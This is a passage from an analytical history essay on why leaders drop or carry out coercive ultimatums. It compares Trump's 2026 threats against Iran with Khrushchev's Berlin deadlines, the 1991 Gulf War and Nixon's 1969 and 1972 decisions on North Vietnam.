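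On 17 May Trump warned that there would be "nothing left" of Iran if it didn't get moving. The next day he said he was holding off a major attack because serious negotiations were under way, and he credited Gulf allies with persuading him. In June he threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD" and to seize Kharg Island, a centre of its oil industry, then called off the strikes after claiming progress with senior Iranian leaders. The two sides signed an interim deal that month, but it broke down in July and American forces bombed Iran for at least two weeks. On 31 July Trump said he was "losing faith" in the talks and would hit Iran very hard. White House officials described the coming attack as a devastating strike on energy infrastructure, but Trump called it off late on 1 August.

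ABC News counted seven such reversals by 3 August. Its entries for 21 March, 26 March, 7 April and 21 April all cover a single threat and its postponements, so Trump had dropped four separate threats, one in the spring and one each in May, June and August.

In the autumn Trump stopped attaching deadlines to his threats. For weeks he suggested that he might escalate after the midterm elections, and on 8 October he promised not to attack before they were held on 3 November, as Associated Press' *Trump says US won't resume military strikes on Iran* (2026) reports. His party lost both houses of Congress. ABC News' *With shifting Iran rhetoric following US elections, Trump leaves Mideast in limbo* (2026) reports that he said the week after the elections that the war was "effectively over" militarily, and a few days later that he no longer needed a deal but "would not hesitate" to act. On 19 November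 he told a Reuters reporter that he would talk about strikes "after the beginning of the year", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump pushes Iran strikes decision to new year*. By 23 November he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no deal, according to Political Wire's *Trump Warns Iran Strikes Could Resume in New Year* (2026).

Trump was no more definite in a speech on 4 December, when he said that American forces could go in "very quickly, very soon" or could "wait a little while" (ANI, *We can finish them off whenever we want*, 2026). He had set no deadline that anyone could accuse him of missing.

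### What American forces hit

American and Israeli attacks had already damaged Iran's electricity supply when Trump made his first threat. On 22 March Iran's energy minister reported heavy damage to water and power infrastructure. In April another Iranian official said that attackers had hit more than 2,000 sites on the power grid in the first phase of the war, but that most power cuts had lasted less than an hour, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Parts of Tehran lost power on 29 March, during the second postponement, after attacks on facilities in the area. Israel may have carried out those attacks, and Trump had suspended only American strikes, so the power cuts don't prove that he broke his pause. On 2 April American missiles brought down part of an unfinished bridge at Karaj, near Tehran, and killed eight people. So in March and April Trump was threatening far larger attacks of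 a kind Iran was already enduring.

The July bombing came closer to what Trump had threatened. It began after Iran resumed firing on ships in the strait, and its first targets were air defences, coastal radar, missile and drone sites, and small boats, according to Associated Press' *How expanding US airstrikes are reaching deep into Iran's bridges* (2026). In an interview reported on 15 July, Trump said American forces would "knock out all their power plants" and all their bridges the following week unless Iran negotiated, as Naharnet's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026) reports. By the morning of 17 July, they had already hit road and rail bridges near Bandar Abbas, Iran's main port, and Iranian state television reported at least seven deaths.

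On 22 July Trump threatened a smaller punishment that he could repeat. American forces would destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran shot at a ship. Channels Television's *Trump Vows Tit-For-Tat Strikes On Iran Power Plants* (2026) reports that the threat covered facilities in and around Tehran.

American forces hit bridges in July, though the counts differ slightly. The Associated Press, using images from state television, counted at least six damaged bridges and a tunnel around Bandar Abbas. The Washington Post's *Trump’s infrastructure strikes leave Iran’s economy battered* cites a tally of at least six bridges and tunnels by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. DW's *US strikes on southern Iran infrastructure widen war* (2026) reports eight bridges destroyed in Hormozgan province.

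It is less clear whether the American strikes hit power plants. On 17 July Iran's Energy Ministry asked people in the southern provinces to use less electricity because of extreme heat and "attacks on power infrastructure". Naharnet's *US strikes bridges, collapses tower at key port* (2026) notes that the ministry did not say whether this meant power plants, transmission lines or other equipment. Three days earlier, a Tehran city councillor had complained about the number of power facilities the attackers had hit, and parts of Khuzestan province lost power after strikes there. American bombs therefore very probably damaged the electricity system. But these reports do not name any power plant that the bombing destroyed, and the damage they describe is far less than the loss of every plant in the country.

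The July strikes count only loosely as partial execution of Trump's threats. The American military said it was protecting shipping, and the strikes on bridges appeared intended to cut off Revolutionary Guard bases at Bandar Abbas from the rest of Iran. Commanders might have chosen some of the same targets even if Trump had made no threats.

The naval blockade of Iran's ports could count as a substitute action. The United States imposed it in April, after Trump called off the strikes and talks in Islamabad failed, and he kept it in place when he extended the ceasefire. In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the economic pain was so great that "there's no need for military action". The blockade may have been a deliberate replacement for the strikes, or Rubio may have given it that purpose in hindsight.

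### Requests from allies and other reasons for waiting

Trump often explained a retreat by saying that someone had asked him to wait. He cited Iran in March, Pakistan in April and the Gulf allies in May. In August he named Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, along with Iranian officials he did not identify. "And frankly, Saudi Arabia didn't want it either," he said, adding that the Saudis thought a deal was imminent. The Associated Press reports that a call with the Saudi crown prince affected his decision.

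The Gulf states had good reason to ask, since they host American bases within range of Iranian missiles and depend on desalination plants for drinking water. When the Americans struck bridges on 17 July, Iran hit a power and desalination plant in Kuwait (Choukeir and Abouhassira, 2026, *US and Iran attack infrastructure, raising fears of escalation*). Five days later a Revolutionary Guard commander warned that attacks on Iran's power plants would cut off electricity to American allies in the region, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (2026, *Attacks on Iran’s power plants will cut electricity to US allies*). The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced an "eye for an eye" doctrine the same day (Gambrell, Binkley and Toropin, 2026, *US military carries out strikes on Iran*). Iran was much more able to cut off power in the Gulf states, whose leaders Trump listened to, than in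 the United States.

In the game with numbers, allied pressure of this kind changes two of the threatener's losses. Retaliation against allies raises the loss from punishing above 4, as long as the threatener cares about those allies or needs their bases. An ally's request to wait also reduces *b*, the loss from backing down, because a leader who backs down as a favour to an ally looks less like he has lost his nerve. This second effect makes the explanation hard to test, because a leader who had already decided to retreat would welcome such a request and might arrange for one.

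Allied pressure can't explain everything. American strikes continued for at least a week after Iran hit the plant in Kuwait and fired missiles at Qatar, so the danger to the Gulf states was not enough to stop Trump in July. He also didn't always do what those states wanted. From August the Emirates repeatedly offered to arrange talks between American officials and the Revolutionary Guards, and Washington declined, according to an Axios report cited by ANI. Allied requests may have mattered most when Trump was considering the largest attacks, because those were the most likely to provoke retaliation against Gulf power and water supplies.

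His claims of progress in the talks have mixed support. In late March he said the talks were going very well, the same week Iran rejected the American proposal. His June claim seems better supported, because the interim deal came that month. The deal that the Saudis supposedly thought was imminent in August had still not been reached by early December.

Munitions were another constraint. The political scientist John Mearsheimer (2026), in *Trump's Big Bluff on Iran*, argues that a shortage of advanced weapons was one of the main reasons the United States ended its first bombing campaign in April. It would need such weapons both to attack Iran and to shoot down what Iran fired back. He was also unimpressed by the autumn build-up. American officials had said a third aircraft carrier was on its way, but he counted only one still in the region, because the new ship was replacing another and a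 further one had already left for Thailand. A shortage could explain the restraint in April and in the autumn. It fits July less well, when the United States had enough munitions for two weeks of strikes, though these were less intense than the opening campaign.

The elections explain the promise of 8 October but not what Trump did afterwards. If only the vote had been holding him back, he could have attacked in November. Instead, he waited for January, when his party would lose control of the Senate.

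Iran's leaders also believed they could bear more pain than Washington and were betting that they would outlast Trump. This helps explain why Iran refused, but it gave Trump a reason to hold back only if he thought they were right. According to the Associated Press, critics suspected that his administration had privately concluded that force alone might not make Iran give in.

### Did the threats work, or did Iran learn to discount them?

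Trump presented the pauses as bargaining successes in which Iran gave ground under threat and he held off attacking in response. Compellence is supposed to work this way, since attacking a target that has begun to yield would destroy its confidence that yielding will spare it. The April ceasefire is the best evidence for this reading. Iran had just turned down a 45-day ceasefire, but it agreed to a two-week one less than two hours before the deadline.

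Still, Iran badly needed the ceasefire, which ended almost six weeks of bombing. If Mearsheimer is right about munitions, the United States needed the pause too. The two governments might have reached the same agreement without the threat. Trump also did not get what he had demanded on 21 March. The strait was still largely closed in late July, and in September Trump rejected an Iranian offer to reopen it within seven days if the United States met certain conditions. ABC News concluded in August that the tactic had not worked. That is correct if the tactic is judged by Trump's original demand, but the threat may have helped bring about the ceasefire.

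On the other reading, Iran learned that it could safely ignore the threats. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose Iran begins by thinking that Trump is equally likely to be a firm leader, who carries out 80 per cent of the threats that a target refuses, or a soft one, who carries out 20 per cent. It then puts the chance of being punished for refusing at 50 per cent, above the 40 per cent needed for the target in the earlier game to comply. If Iran refuses and nothing happens, it should think a soft leader four times as likely as a firm one. Its estimate drops to 32 per cent, so a single dropped threat is enough to make refusal the better choice. If a second deadline passes without punishment, the estimate falls to about 24 per cent.

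The calculation assumes that Iran refused. If Iran had quietly conceded something, a firm leader would have paused too, and Iran would have learned nothing about Trump's resolve from the pause. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, but Iran's leaders know what they offered. The pause could therefore have looked weak in Washington without damaging Trump's credibility in Tehran. If Iran had conceded nothing, his announcements of progress might have reassured Americans while Iran's leaders became less afraid of him.

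The discounting explanation only partly fits Iran's behaviour in July. Iran kept attacking ships after Trump threatened to destroy all its power plants and bridges, which is what we would expect if it no longer believed him. But after American forces began bombing the bridges, Iran stepped up its attacks on ships and on Gulf countries. If Iran had refused only because it didn't believe the threat, the bombing should have made it more cautious.

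Distrust could produce the same refusals. On 4 December Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran was still ready for dialogue, but that "those who claim to be in favour of dialogue attacked us three times". He was complaining about a lack of assurance, which can make a threat fail even when the target fully believes it.

The timing of Iran's concessions could help separate these explanations. If the threats were working, Iran should have made concessions shortly before deadlines and stopped when Trump lifted the pressure. The promise of 8 October is a rough test, because it ruled out an attack for nearly four weeks. Araghchi said that day that he expected Iran to reply formally to an American counterproposal within days, so the talks did not stop at once. But no deal followed, and in late November Trump complained that the Iranians were "more aggressive now than before the election".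 They may have stopped believing him or been encouraged by his party's defeat.

The threats did not achieve steadily less over time, as we would expect if Iran was discounting them more and more. Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April, the May threat achieved little, Iran agreed to an interim deal in June, and the August threat had produced no settlement by December.

Records of what Iran's leaders said to one another on 6 and 7 April would be much better evidence. They could show whether those leaders expected the strikes that night, and whether that expectation was why they accepted a ceasefire after rejecting one two days earlier. To judge whether Trump was bluffing, historians would also need the orders that American forces had received by then. They have many of the planning papers for 1969, but their evidence for 2026 is mostly public statements by people who were still negotiating.

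## Explanation one: punishment no longer served a purpose

The simplest explanation for a dropped ultimatum, as the numerical game illustrated, is that once the target has refused, the threatener will lose money, lives or allies by punishing it, without recovering the compliance the threat was supposed to produce. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly". Unless the threatener wants sport or revenge, suffering is useful only for influencing what somebody does. A leader who reasons this way has grounds to back down even without protests, scruples or a loss of nerve.

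Force can also take what a leader wants, though. Schelling distinguished this from making someone hand it over. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave. He can threaten to cut off the heating or to carry the tenant out. If the tenant refuses to go, cutting off the heating only makes the tenant cold, while carrying him out gets the flat back. In a passage that the Stimson Center reproduces, Schelling wrote that brute force works by being used, whereas the power to hurt works best as an unused threat. If this explanation is right, we should expect leaders to usually drop punishments that only hurt and carry out threats when force can itself secure what they demanded.

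### Khrushchev's Berlin deadlines

West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, but American, British and French troops occupied it, and East Germans could escape to the West through it. In *The Berlin Ultimatum* (1958), a note dated 27 November, the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed turning West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". Moscow would leave Western military traffic alone for six months. If the governments had not reached an adequate agreement by then, it would give East Germany control of the access routes.

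Carrying out this threat would have hurt the West, but it would also have secured part of Khrushchev's aim. He wanted the West to recognise East Germany, and if East German officials ran the access routes, Western governments would have to deal with them. He had described the threat in those terms to the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, on 10 November, according to minutes translated by Selvage in *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*. At that point he planned to withdraw Soviet officials from Berlin without negotiating and let the Western powers turn to the East Germans. He expected tension and some kind of economic blockade, but told the Poles, "War will not result from it." If he had still believed this six months later, he would have had good reason to go ahead.

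Instead, the deadline of 27 May 1959 passed quietly. The West had combined its refusal with an offer to talk. In February, the Western governments proposed a conference of foreign ministers, which opened in Geneva on 11 May with both German states as observers. In March, as *Eisenhower on the Second Berlin Crisis* records, the American president told the public that the United States would not give in to Soviet pressure. The historian Hope Harrison, who translated the minutes of Khrushchev's June meetings with the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, concludes that Khrushchev had achieved two major objectives in under six months: talks about Berlin and de facto recognition of East Germany.

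Khrushchev told Ulbricht on 18 June that he didn't know whether he would ever sign the treaty. But the prospect of it had a sobering effect on the West, and he called it a "Damocles' sword, which we must hold over them". If he had signed, he could no longer have used the treaty to extract concessions, and he would have had to face the West's response. Ulbricht agreed that signing would make the situation worse and that East Germany's economy was not ready for that.

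The lapse still embarrassed Khrushchev's allies. Paul Scholz, a deputy head of the East German government, said everyone in the country had expected something to happen on 27 May and advised against naming another date. Khrushchev also wanted to avoid one in their joint statement. But on 9 June his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had offered to let the Western powers keep their rights in Berlin for one more year, and on 19 June Khrushchev publicly gave a proposed committee of East and West Germans a year and a half to agree on a treaty. Western delegates took these as new deadlines and called a recess. The extension was more confused than a simple six-month postponement, and it came after the original date had passed. In August, Moscow and Washington announced that Khrushchev would visit the United States. He valued the invitation more than the Geneva talks.

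In November 1960 Khrushchev promised Ulbricht a treaty by the end of 1961, and at their summit in Vienna in June 1961 he gave President John F. Kennedy the same deadline. By then so many people were leaving through West Berlin that East Germany's economy was in danger of collapse. Khrushchev had assured Ulbricht that the communist countries would make up for any losses from a Western embargo, but he had not asked them first. When their leaders met in Moscow in early August, Gomułka said they could not help East Germany at the expense of their own development. János Kádár of Hungary pointed out that 30 per cent of his country's trade was with the West. The day before the meeting, Western representatives had agreed to impose an embargo on the whole communist bloc if the Soviets or East Germans cut off West Berlin. Khrushchev now had a better idea of the harm the treaty might do, though it had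 not necessarily become much more dangerous since 1958.

### What the Berlin Wall replaced

On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the border around West Berlin and began building the Wall. This substitute action did not punish the Western powers, whose troops stayed in the city and kept their access routes. The most urgent problem behind Khrushchev's ultimatum was that East Germans were leaving. The Wall stopped them and did not require Western agreement, so Khrushchev could deal with that problem even though the West had refused to make West Berlin a free city.

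The Berlin Wall gave Khrushchev something he badly needed, which made the treaty he had threatened less valuable to him. Nixon's secret alert of October 1969 was a different sort of substitute for carrying out a threat, because it did nothing by itself to end the war.

In October 1961 Khrushchev withdrew the end-of-year deadline. That month he asked Gomułka what they would gain and lose by signing the peace treaty. The rough notes of the conversation list only losses. The West might impose an embargo, which the Soviet Union could easily withstand but which might hurt East Germany, Poland and Hungary. When Ulbricht pressed him again in February 1962, Khrushchev replied, "What is pushing us to a peace treaty? Nothing." He said that by closing the border they had achieved "the maximum of what was possible". He complained that Ulbricht wanted to sign while the Soviet Union provided the economic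 support.

Khrushchev comes close to stating the explanation himself here, and his officials and allies recorded it at the time. But he was also trying to persuade his listeners. Selvage points out that the embargo argument suited Gomułka's interests and contradicted what Khrushchev had said earlier, so it may have been partly an excuse. In the same conversation, Khrushchev said that the Americans had asked him to wait four to six weeks, but Selvage could not find this request in the American records of the talks. Selvage thinks the growing quarrel with China may have mattered too. Harrison thinks Khrushchev feared what Ulbricht would do with control of the access routes. Khrushchev also acknowledged some risk of war, telling Ulbricht that he believed a treaty would not lead to one, "but who can guarantee that?"

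Any of these reasons might lead a calculating leader not to sign. That is a strength of the explanation but also a weakness, because almost any retreat can be explained by pointing to some cost. Khrushchev's remark about the border is better evidence because it identifies something specific that he had wanted from the treaty and no longer needed.

### Iraq's refusal in January 1991

The United Nations Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, and authorised other states to use "all necessary means" if it stayed. Iraq stayed, and the American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January. Force could still serve a purpose after the refusal because the coalition was demanding territory, which an army can take without the consent of the army that holds it.

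The bombing also put pressure on Iraq's government. By 22 February it had accepted a Soviet plan under which its troops would leave within three weeks of a ceasefire. President George H. W. Bush rejected the plan and gave Iraq until noon the next day to start withdrawing. Coalition ground forces attacked on 24 February, and within about four days they had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Bush could therefore get what he had demanded by force, whether or not the bombing changed Saddam Hussein's mind. Nixon could not do the same in 1969, because he wanted Hanoi to agree to a settlement and could not impose that agreement by mining a harbour.

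Iraq is the clearest case for this explanation, but it differed from the others in other ways too. The Security Council had approved the use of force, and the United States had assembled a huge army in the desert that it could not easily keep there. Bush might have felt bound to attack even if an attack had been less likely to recover Kuwait.

### Nixon mines Haiphong in 1972

Nixon's second decision about attacking North Vietnam is a closer comparison because the president, the enemy and many of the targets were the same. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam began the Easter Offensive, a large invasion of the South with tanks and heavy guns. HistoryNet's *How Nixon's Operation Linebacker Countered North Vietnam's All-Out Bid* describes his quick response. The South lost the provincial capital of Quang Tri on 1 May, and the next day Kissinger met Hanoi's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, in Paris without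 result. On 4 May Moorer, by now chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, offered a plan to mine Haiphong. Nixon approved it immediately and a bombing campaign the next day.

The campaign, Operation Linebacker, lasted until October. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *May 10, 1972*, American aircraft dropped more than 150,000 tons of bombs on the North, hitting targets including bridges, power plants and fuel stores. Burr and Kimball regard the Duck Hook plans as a forerunner of Linebacker. Rembrandt Robinson, the naval officer who had worked on those plans, was commanding a flotilla in the Gulf of Tonkin when he died in a helicopter crash that May.

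The White House's *National Security Council Meeting* (1972), the minutes of a long discussion on 8 May, shows what Nixon and his advisers thought had changed. Nixon had approved the mining four days earlier but presented the decision as still open, so the meeting may have been partly for show. He still had to justify the plan to people who doubted it.

The invasion had made North Vietnam's supplies a better target. The fighting was slack in October 1969, but in 1972 Hanoi had an army in the field. Moorer told the meeting that this army had far more vehicles and artillery than in 1968 and used supplies much faster. Nixon added that the enemy had lost the use of the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Kissinger said mining would force Hanoi to find another route for 2.2 million tons of seaborne imports, when it was bringing in only 300,000 tons by rail. If the Americans could cut both the sea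 and rail routes, they would weaken the invading army whether or not Hanoi's leaders changed their minds.

The doubters had good arguments too. Laird said that Hanoi had enough oil for four months and received almost all its military equipment by rail, though Moorer replied that nobody had been able to verify how some of it arrived. The CIA thought Hanoi could move most supplies by rail instead. Nixon himself expected no real effect on the fighting for three or four months, by which time the South might have collapsed.

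In *Sticks and Carrots, Fighting and Talking, Stalemate and Compromise*, Kimball (2011) reports that American agencies later gave most of the credit for stopping the offensive to the bombing of North Vietnamese troops in the South. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander there, had wanted more aircraft for that battle. Kimball thinks Nixon attacked the North anyway partly to leave it unable to invade again for a year or two after the Americans had gone. Force could achieve that without Hanoi's agreement, which made the same mines more useful than they would have been in 1969.

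Doing nothing had also become more dangerous. The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam when Nixon made his threat in 1969, and only 69,000 by May 1972. The smaller force meant fewer American casualties, but Nixon had promised not to send ground troops back, so he had little left besides air and sea power. John Connally, the Treasury Secretary, warned of a "Dunkirk" in which the enemy trapped the remaining troops. In 1969 Nixon could drop the attack and rely on Vietnamization, but by 1972 Vietnamization was failing. He told the meeting that he would more likely than not fail if he did nothing, and more likely than not succeed if he went ahead.

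Changed relations with Moscow and Beijing gave Nixon reasons both to escalate and to hold back. He had visited China in February and was due in Moscow in late May, so he had more to lose than in 1969. Kissinger thought the Soviets would probably cancel the summit if the Americans mined the ports. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) prints a memo in which Nixon told Kissinger that the summit could not be "the primary consideration". Nixon planned to cancel it himself unless the situation improved by 15 May or Moscow promised to help end the war.

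But the Soviet and Chinese governments now also had something to lose, and Kimball notes that both had been advising Hanoi to compromise. The Soviets did not cancel the summit, and Nixon went to Moscow while the mines were in place. The wider war Kissinger had warned of in 1969 was probably less likely in 1972, though nobody at the meeting could count on that.

The mining was a delayed execution of the 1969 ultimatum only in a loose sense, because in July 1969 Nixon had demanded that Hanoi help end the war, and in 1972 he was responding to an invasion. The mining more closely matches a warning in his televised speech of 3 November 1969, two days after the deadline, when he said he would take strong measures if increased enemy action endangered the remaining American forces. That warning was a deterrent threat, but he carried it out using ideas from a plan his staff had drawn up for a compellent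 one.

He did not give up on coercion in 1972 either. He hoped the bombing would also push Hanoi into an acceptable peace, and on 8 May he told congressional leaders that he would keep pursuing diplomatic options, according to the State Department. Edward Brynn, the department's acting historian, later wrote that in this period "force drove diplomacy". Kimball disputes this. In October Hanoi dropped its demand that President Thieu leave office, but the settlement also left out the old American demand that North Vietnamese troops leave the South. The bombing may have helped produce this compromise, which gave the South only a limited chance of surviving.

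### How much of the record this explains

| Action | Could it secure the aim without the other side's consent? | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet treaty with East Germany, 1958–61 | Partly. It would have put East Germans in charge of the access routes, but Western troops could have stayed. | Dropped it |
| Attack on North Vietnam, 1969 | No. Only Hanoi could agree to a settlement. | Dropped it |
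| Expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait, 1991 | Yes. | Carried it out |
| Mining and bombing of North Vietnam, 1972 | Partly. It could weaken the invading army but not produce a settlement. | Carried it out |
| Destruction of Iran's power plants, 2026 | No. It would not have reopened the Strait of Hormuz. | Dropped it, apart from more limited strikes |

The three clear cases fit the explanation. So does a detail of the Iranian one, because the targets American forces did hit in July included missile sites and small boats, and destroying those could make shipping safer without Iran's cooperation. The two cases marked "partly" came out differently, and the difference seems to be what else the leader could do. Khrushchev had found a less dangerous way to stop the refugees, while Nixon thought the alternative to mining was probably defeat. Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, however,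 and a historian who picked others might find a less consistent pattern.

The distinction between punishment and denial is also less sharp than the table suggests. In his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape defined punishment as hurting civilians so that their government will give in, and denial as stopping an enemy from achieving its aims by military means. War on the Rocks reports that critics often found his categories too mechanistic. The mines at Haiphong, for example, could deprive an army of fuel and make life harder for civilians at the same time, and Nixon wanted to use them both to weaken the North and to bargain with it.

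A harder problem for this explanation is that if punishment serves no purpose after a refusal, the leader could have foreseen that when making the threat. Nixon did not need three months to learn that a treaty would still require Hanoi's agreement after any bombing. We need a further reason why he threatened an attack, prepared for it and then stopped. He might have been bluffing, but the secret preparations count against that. More plausibly, he expected the threat to work and did not think hard about a refusal until he faced one, or he learned things in the meantime that made the attack look worse.

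Nixon might also have thought that attacking would serve a purpose even after Hanoi refused, because a threatener can punish in instalments. In the passage that the Stimson Center reproduces, Schelling says that the threat of "more damage to come" can make someone yield. Duck Hook was a plan of this kind, with pauses for a diplomatic answer, so the claim that punishment gains nothing after a refusal is too strong. It is more defensible to say that Nixon came to doubt that the first instalments would make Hanoi yield. By early October 1969 he had concluded that his threats had made no impression, which gave him some reason for that doubt, although Hanoi might still have responded to bombing after ignoring his warnings.

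### Protecting the next threat

A leader might also punish one refusal so that other targets, or the same target later on, will believe the next threat. This is the main objection to the explanation, because it gives a purpose even to punishment that only hurts the target. Selten's chain store had the same motive for its price war. The benefit should matter most for the threats Schelling called hard to make, which commit a country to something it might prefer not to do. A country's threat to defend its own territory is believable without any past punishment.

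Leaders do talk this way. According to the White House minutes of the meeting on 8 May 1972, Nixon said that a communist victory could put a credible American foreign policy at risk, and Vice President Spiro Agnew said that doing nothing more would be "giving testimony to our weakness". But they were worried about losing South Vietnam, which is not the same as failing to carry out a threat. Rogers, the Secretary of State, said that mining the ports and still failing would be "more damaging to our prestige". Punishment protects later threats only if observers conclude that the threatener is willing and able to punish again, and a damaging failure might lead them to conclude the opposite.

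Nixon's decision in 1969 also counts against the objection. He worried that the communists would take his inaction for weakness, yet he chose a secret alert instead of an attack. Either he thought the alert would protect his credibility well enough, or he thought protecting it didn't justify the consequences of an attack.

To show that punishing benefits the threatener in this way, historians would need evidence from the next target. The best evidence would be records from before that target decided, in which its leaders gave an earlier punishment as a reason to comply or an earlier retreat as a reason to refuse. Historians would also have to show that the gain exceeded what the threatener lost by punishing, and allow for the possibility that leaders who punish are stronger to begin with, so that later targets would have feared them anyway. The threatener's statements about its own credibility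 can't settle this, because they show only what it hoped others would think.

The evidence from the targets is thin, but it does not suggest that dropping one deadline destroys the credibility of later threats. Khrushchev let his first deadline lapse in 1959, and two years later Western governments took his new one seriously enough to plan an embargo. They may have thought Berlin too important to ignore even an unlikely threat. In Kimball's account, when Hanoi's leaders decided late in 1971 to launch the Easter Offensive, they faced the prospect of American bombing around the Red River Delta the following year. If they took that prospect seriously, the cancelled attack of 1969 had not convinced them that Nixon would never bomb, although it might still have made them think bombing less likely. The minutes of their discussions that winter might show how it affected them, if they mention the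 1969 ultimatum.

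## Explanation two: opposition at home and inside the government

If Nixon could have foreseen in July 1969 that punishing Hanoi would gain nothing, something else must explain why he changed course in October. Opposition at home is a candidate because it can grow between the threat and the deadline. A leader also needs other people to carry out a punishment. Ministers control the forces and much of the information, officers write the plans, and legislators vote the money. Protesters can make the punishment unpopular. On this view, Nixon was willing to attack North Vietnam, and Barack Obama to strike Syria in 2013, until domestic opposition made it too hard.

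Some opponents can block a leader's order, while others can only make carrying it out worse for the leader. In the numerical game, an opponent who can block the order removes the threatener's option to punish, however much backing down will hurt. The others prevent the punishment only if they make punishing worse for the threatener than backing down. A leader facing them still has a choice, so their opposition can't explain a retreat without some account of how much the leader valued the punishment.

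Opposition can also make the target more likely to refuse, because news that the threatener's ministers are divided can make the threat less credible. The same opponents can then make it harder for the leader to punish the refusal.

### Laird and Rogers

Laird wanted to hand the war over to the South Vietnamese, and he had already done much to commit Nixon to that. The Defense Department's *Secretaries of Defense Historical Series* recounts that in August 1969 he rewrote the mission of American forces in Vietnam to put Vietnamization first. Kissinger later claimed that Nixon had decided against the new wording at the last minute, but that Laird had already sent it out. The official historians note that Kissinger did not explain why Nixon failed to countermand it. On 16 September Nixon announced a larger troop cut than the Joint Chiefs had recommended, and three days later he cancelled the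 November and December draft calls. He could still bomb the North, but he had publicly committed himself to scaling down the war only a few weeks before he was due to escalate.

The National Security Archive's *Air and Naval Operations Against North Vietnam* (1969) reproduces Laird's October memorandum against the Joint Chiefs' plan. Laird expected demonstrations in the United States and at its embassies abroad, especially if the North had done nothing to provoke the attack. He thought people would allege that the military had taken control of the country. If American casualties rose, he wrote, the public reaction "could be devastating". He guessed that the plan would add $1 billion to $5 billion a year to the cost of the war. He noted that American aircraft had flown only about 240 sorties a day over the North in November 1966 and November 1967, while the plan called for 797 on its first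 full day.

Laird told Nixon that even the Chiefs did not claim their plan would be decisive. The Defense Department historians think he was hinting at reservations among the Chiefs to undermine the plan. The Chiefs did have reservations, but because they wanted more force. In the spring they had wanted real military action, fearing that feints would convince Hanoi that the United States was bluffing, and in October Wheeler objected that the attack was too short. Kissinger wanted short blows of increasing severity and thought the Chiefs' plan would not deliver them. Laird wanted no attack, and those who did want one disagreed about its form. This lack of unanimity was one of Kissinger's reasons for advising Nixon to wait.

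There is less evidence of Rogers's opposition than of Laird's. Burr and Kimball list both men as opponents of escalation, but they quote a memorandum by Laird and none by Rogers. At the meeting with the Chiefs on 11 October, the Attorney General, John Mitchell, said that Rogers should not take a soft line in a television interview the next day. On 14 October Nixon's chief of staff, Haldeman (1969), wrote in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* that Kissinger could not get Rogers to agree to keep quiet, and that Rogers "has Laird unhooked too". Nixon had just decided to make no more concessions before his speech of 3 November, and he wanted everyone to sound consistent. Rogers could not stop an attack, but a conciliatory statement from the Secretary of State could give Hanoi a reason to doubt the threat.

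Neither man could block the attack, though their resistance made it harder for Nixon to order one. Laird wanted to postpone the secret nuclear alert that same month, but it went ahead on time. Both men were still in office in May 1972, when they voiced doubts about mining Haiphong, and Nixon mined it anyway.

Congress came closer to having a veto. According to the State Department record of 11 October, Nixon told the Chiefs that neither the public nor Congress would affect his decisions, and that he was prepared to take "a public relations shock" if he could reach his goal. But he said that if Congress cut the money for the war, "then we are finished". Laird thought the money was probably safe until at least October 1970, so Congress was unlikely to block an attack planned for November 1969. Nixon could still fear that, after an unpopular attack, voters would elect a Congress that ended the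 war on its own terms.

### What Nixon said about the demonstrations

On 27 September, Nixon asked Kissinger whether the attack could come before the Moratorium, the one-day national protest of 15 October. He did not want to seem to be reacting to the protest. According to notes of the call published by the National Security Archive, he also said that the country would take "a dimmer view after the move than before". He wanted to act before the first protest because another would follow in November.

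Opposition at home was also an argument for attacking. Earlier in the same call, Kissinger said recent events showed that "the long route", meaning gradual withdrawal, could not possibly work. Nixon agreed, and the notes continue that "the doves and the public are making it impossible". If Americans were going to lose patience anyway, a short, violent campaign might have looked better than a slow withdrawal. In the game's terms, the protests raised Nixon's losses from both backing down and punishing. He already knew the dates of the demonstrations when he asked to bring the attack forward, so they alone can't explain why he dropped the attack about a week later.

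The length of the campaign probably mattered more. Nixon doubted that public support would last as long as the attacks might, and Laird had forecast relatively high support for only three months. According to the National Security Archive, Anthony Lake, one of the planners, had warned on 17 September that each new package of attacks would be harder to sell at home, so he wanted the first to be as tough as possible. Punishing a target in stages gives it repeated chances to yield, but also lets opponents at home organise between attacks.

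The Archive's summary of the September call wrongly attributes to Nixon a fear that an attack in early November might produce "horrible results" through "a massive adverse reaction" among demonstrators. Neither phrase is in the notes of the call. They come from Haldeman's diary entry of 23 October, which is about Nixon's coming speech. Haldeman thought liberals were deliberately building up hopes of a breakthrough, and that the disappointment could feed the demonstrations of 13–15 November. The entry shows how nervous the White House was about the protests, but the fear was Haldeman's and was not about bombing.

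### The protesters and Hanoi

*How anti-Vietnam War protests thwarted Nixon's plans and saved lives* (2019), published by Waging Nonviolence, credits the autumn demonstrations with preventing the escalation. *The Movement and the "Madman"*, a 2023 television documentary, also presents the movement as forcing Nixon to abandon his plans. The National Security Archive makes the weaker claim, in its notes on the documents, that the demonstrations "helped shape" his decision.

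If Nixon had decided by 6 October, the protests themselves came too late to influence his decision. The Moratorium, which drew more than two million people by Waging Nonviolence's count, took place at least nine days later. The turnout could still have influenced Kissinger's advice of 17 October to defer the planning, and the expectation of a large protest could have influenced Nixon's decision. The movement may also have grown partly because the war was dragging on. It was "relatively dormant" when Nixon sent the ultimatum, according to American Foreign Relations' *Public Opinion Nixon and the vietnam war*, and activists planned the new demonstrations after the summer passed without peace.

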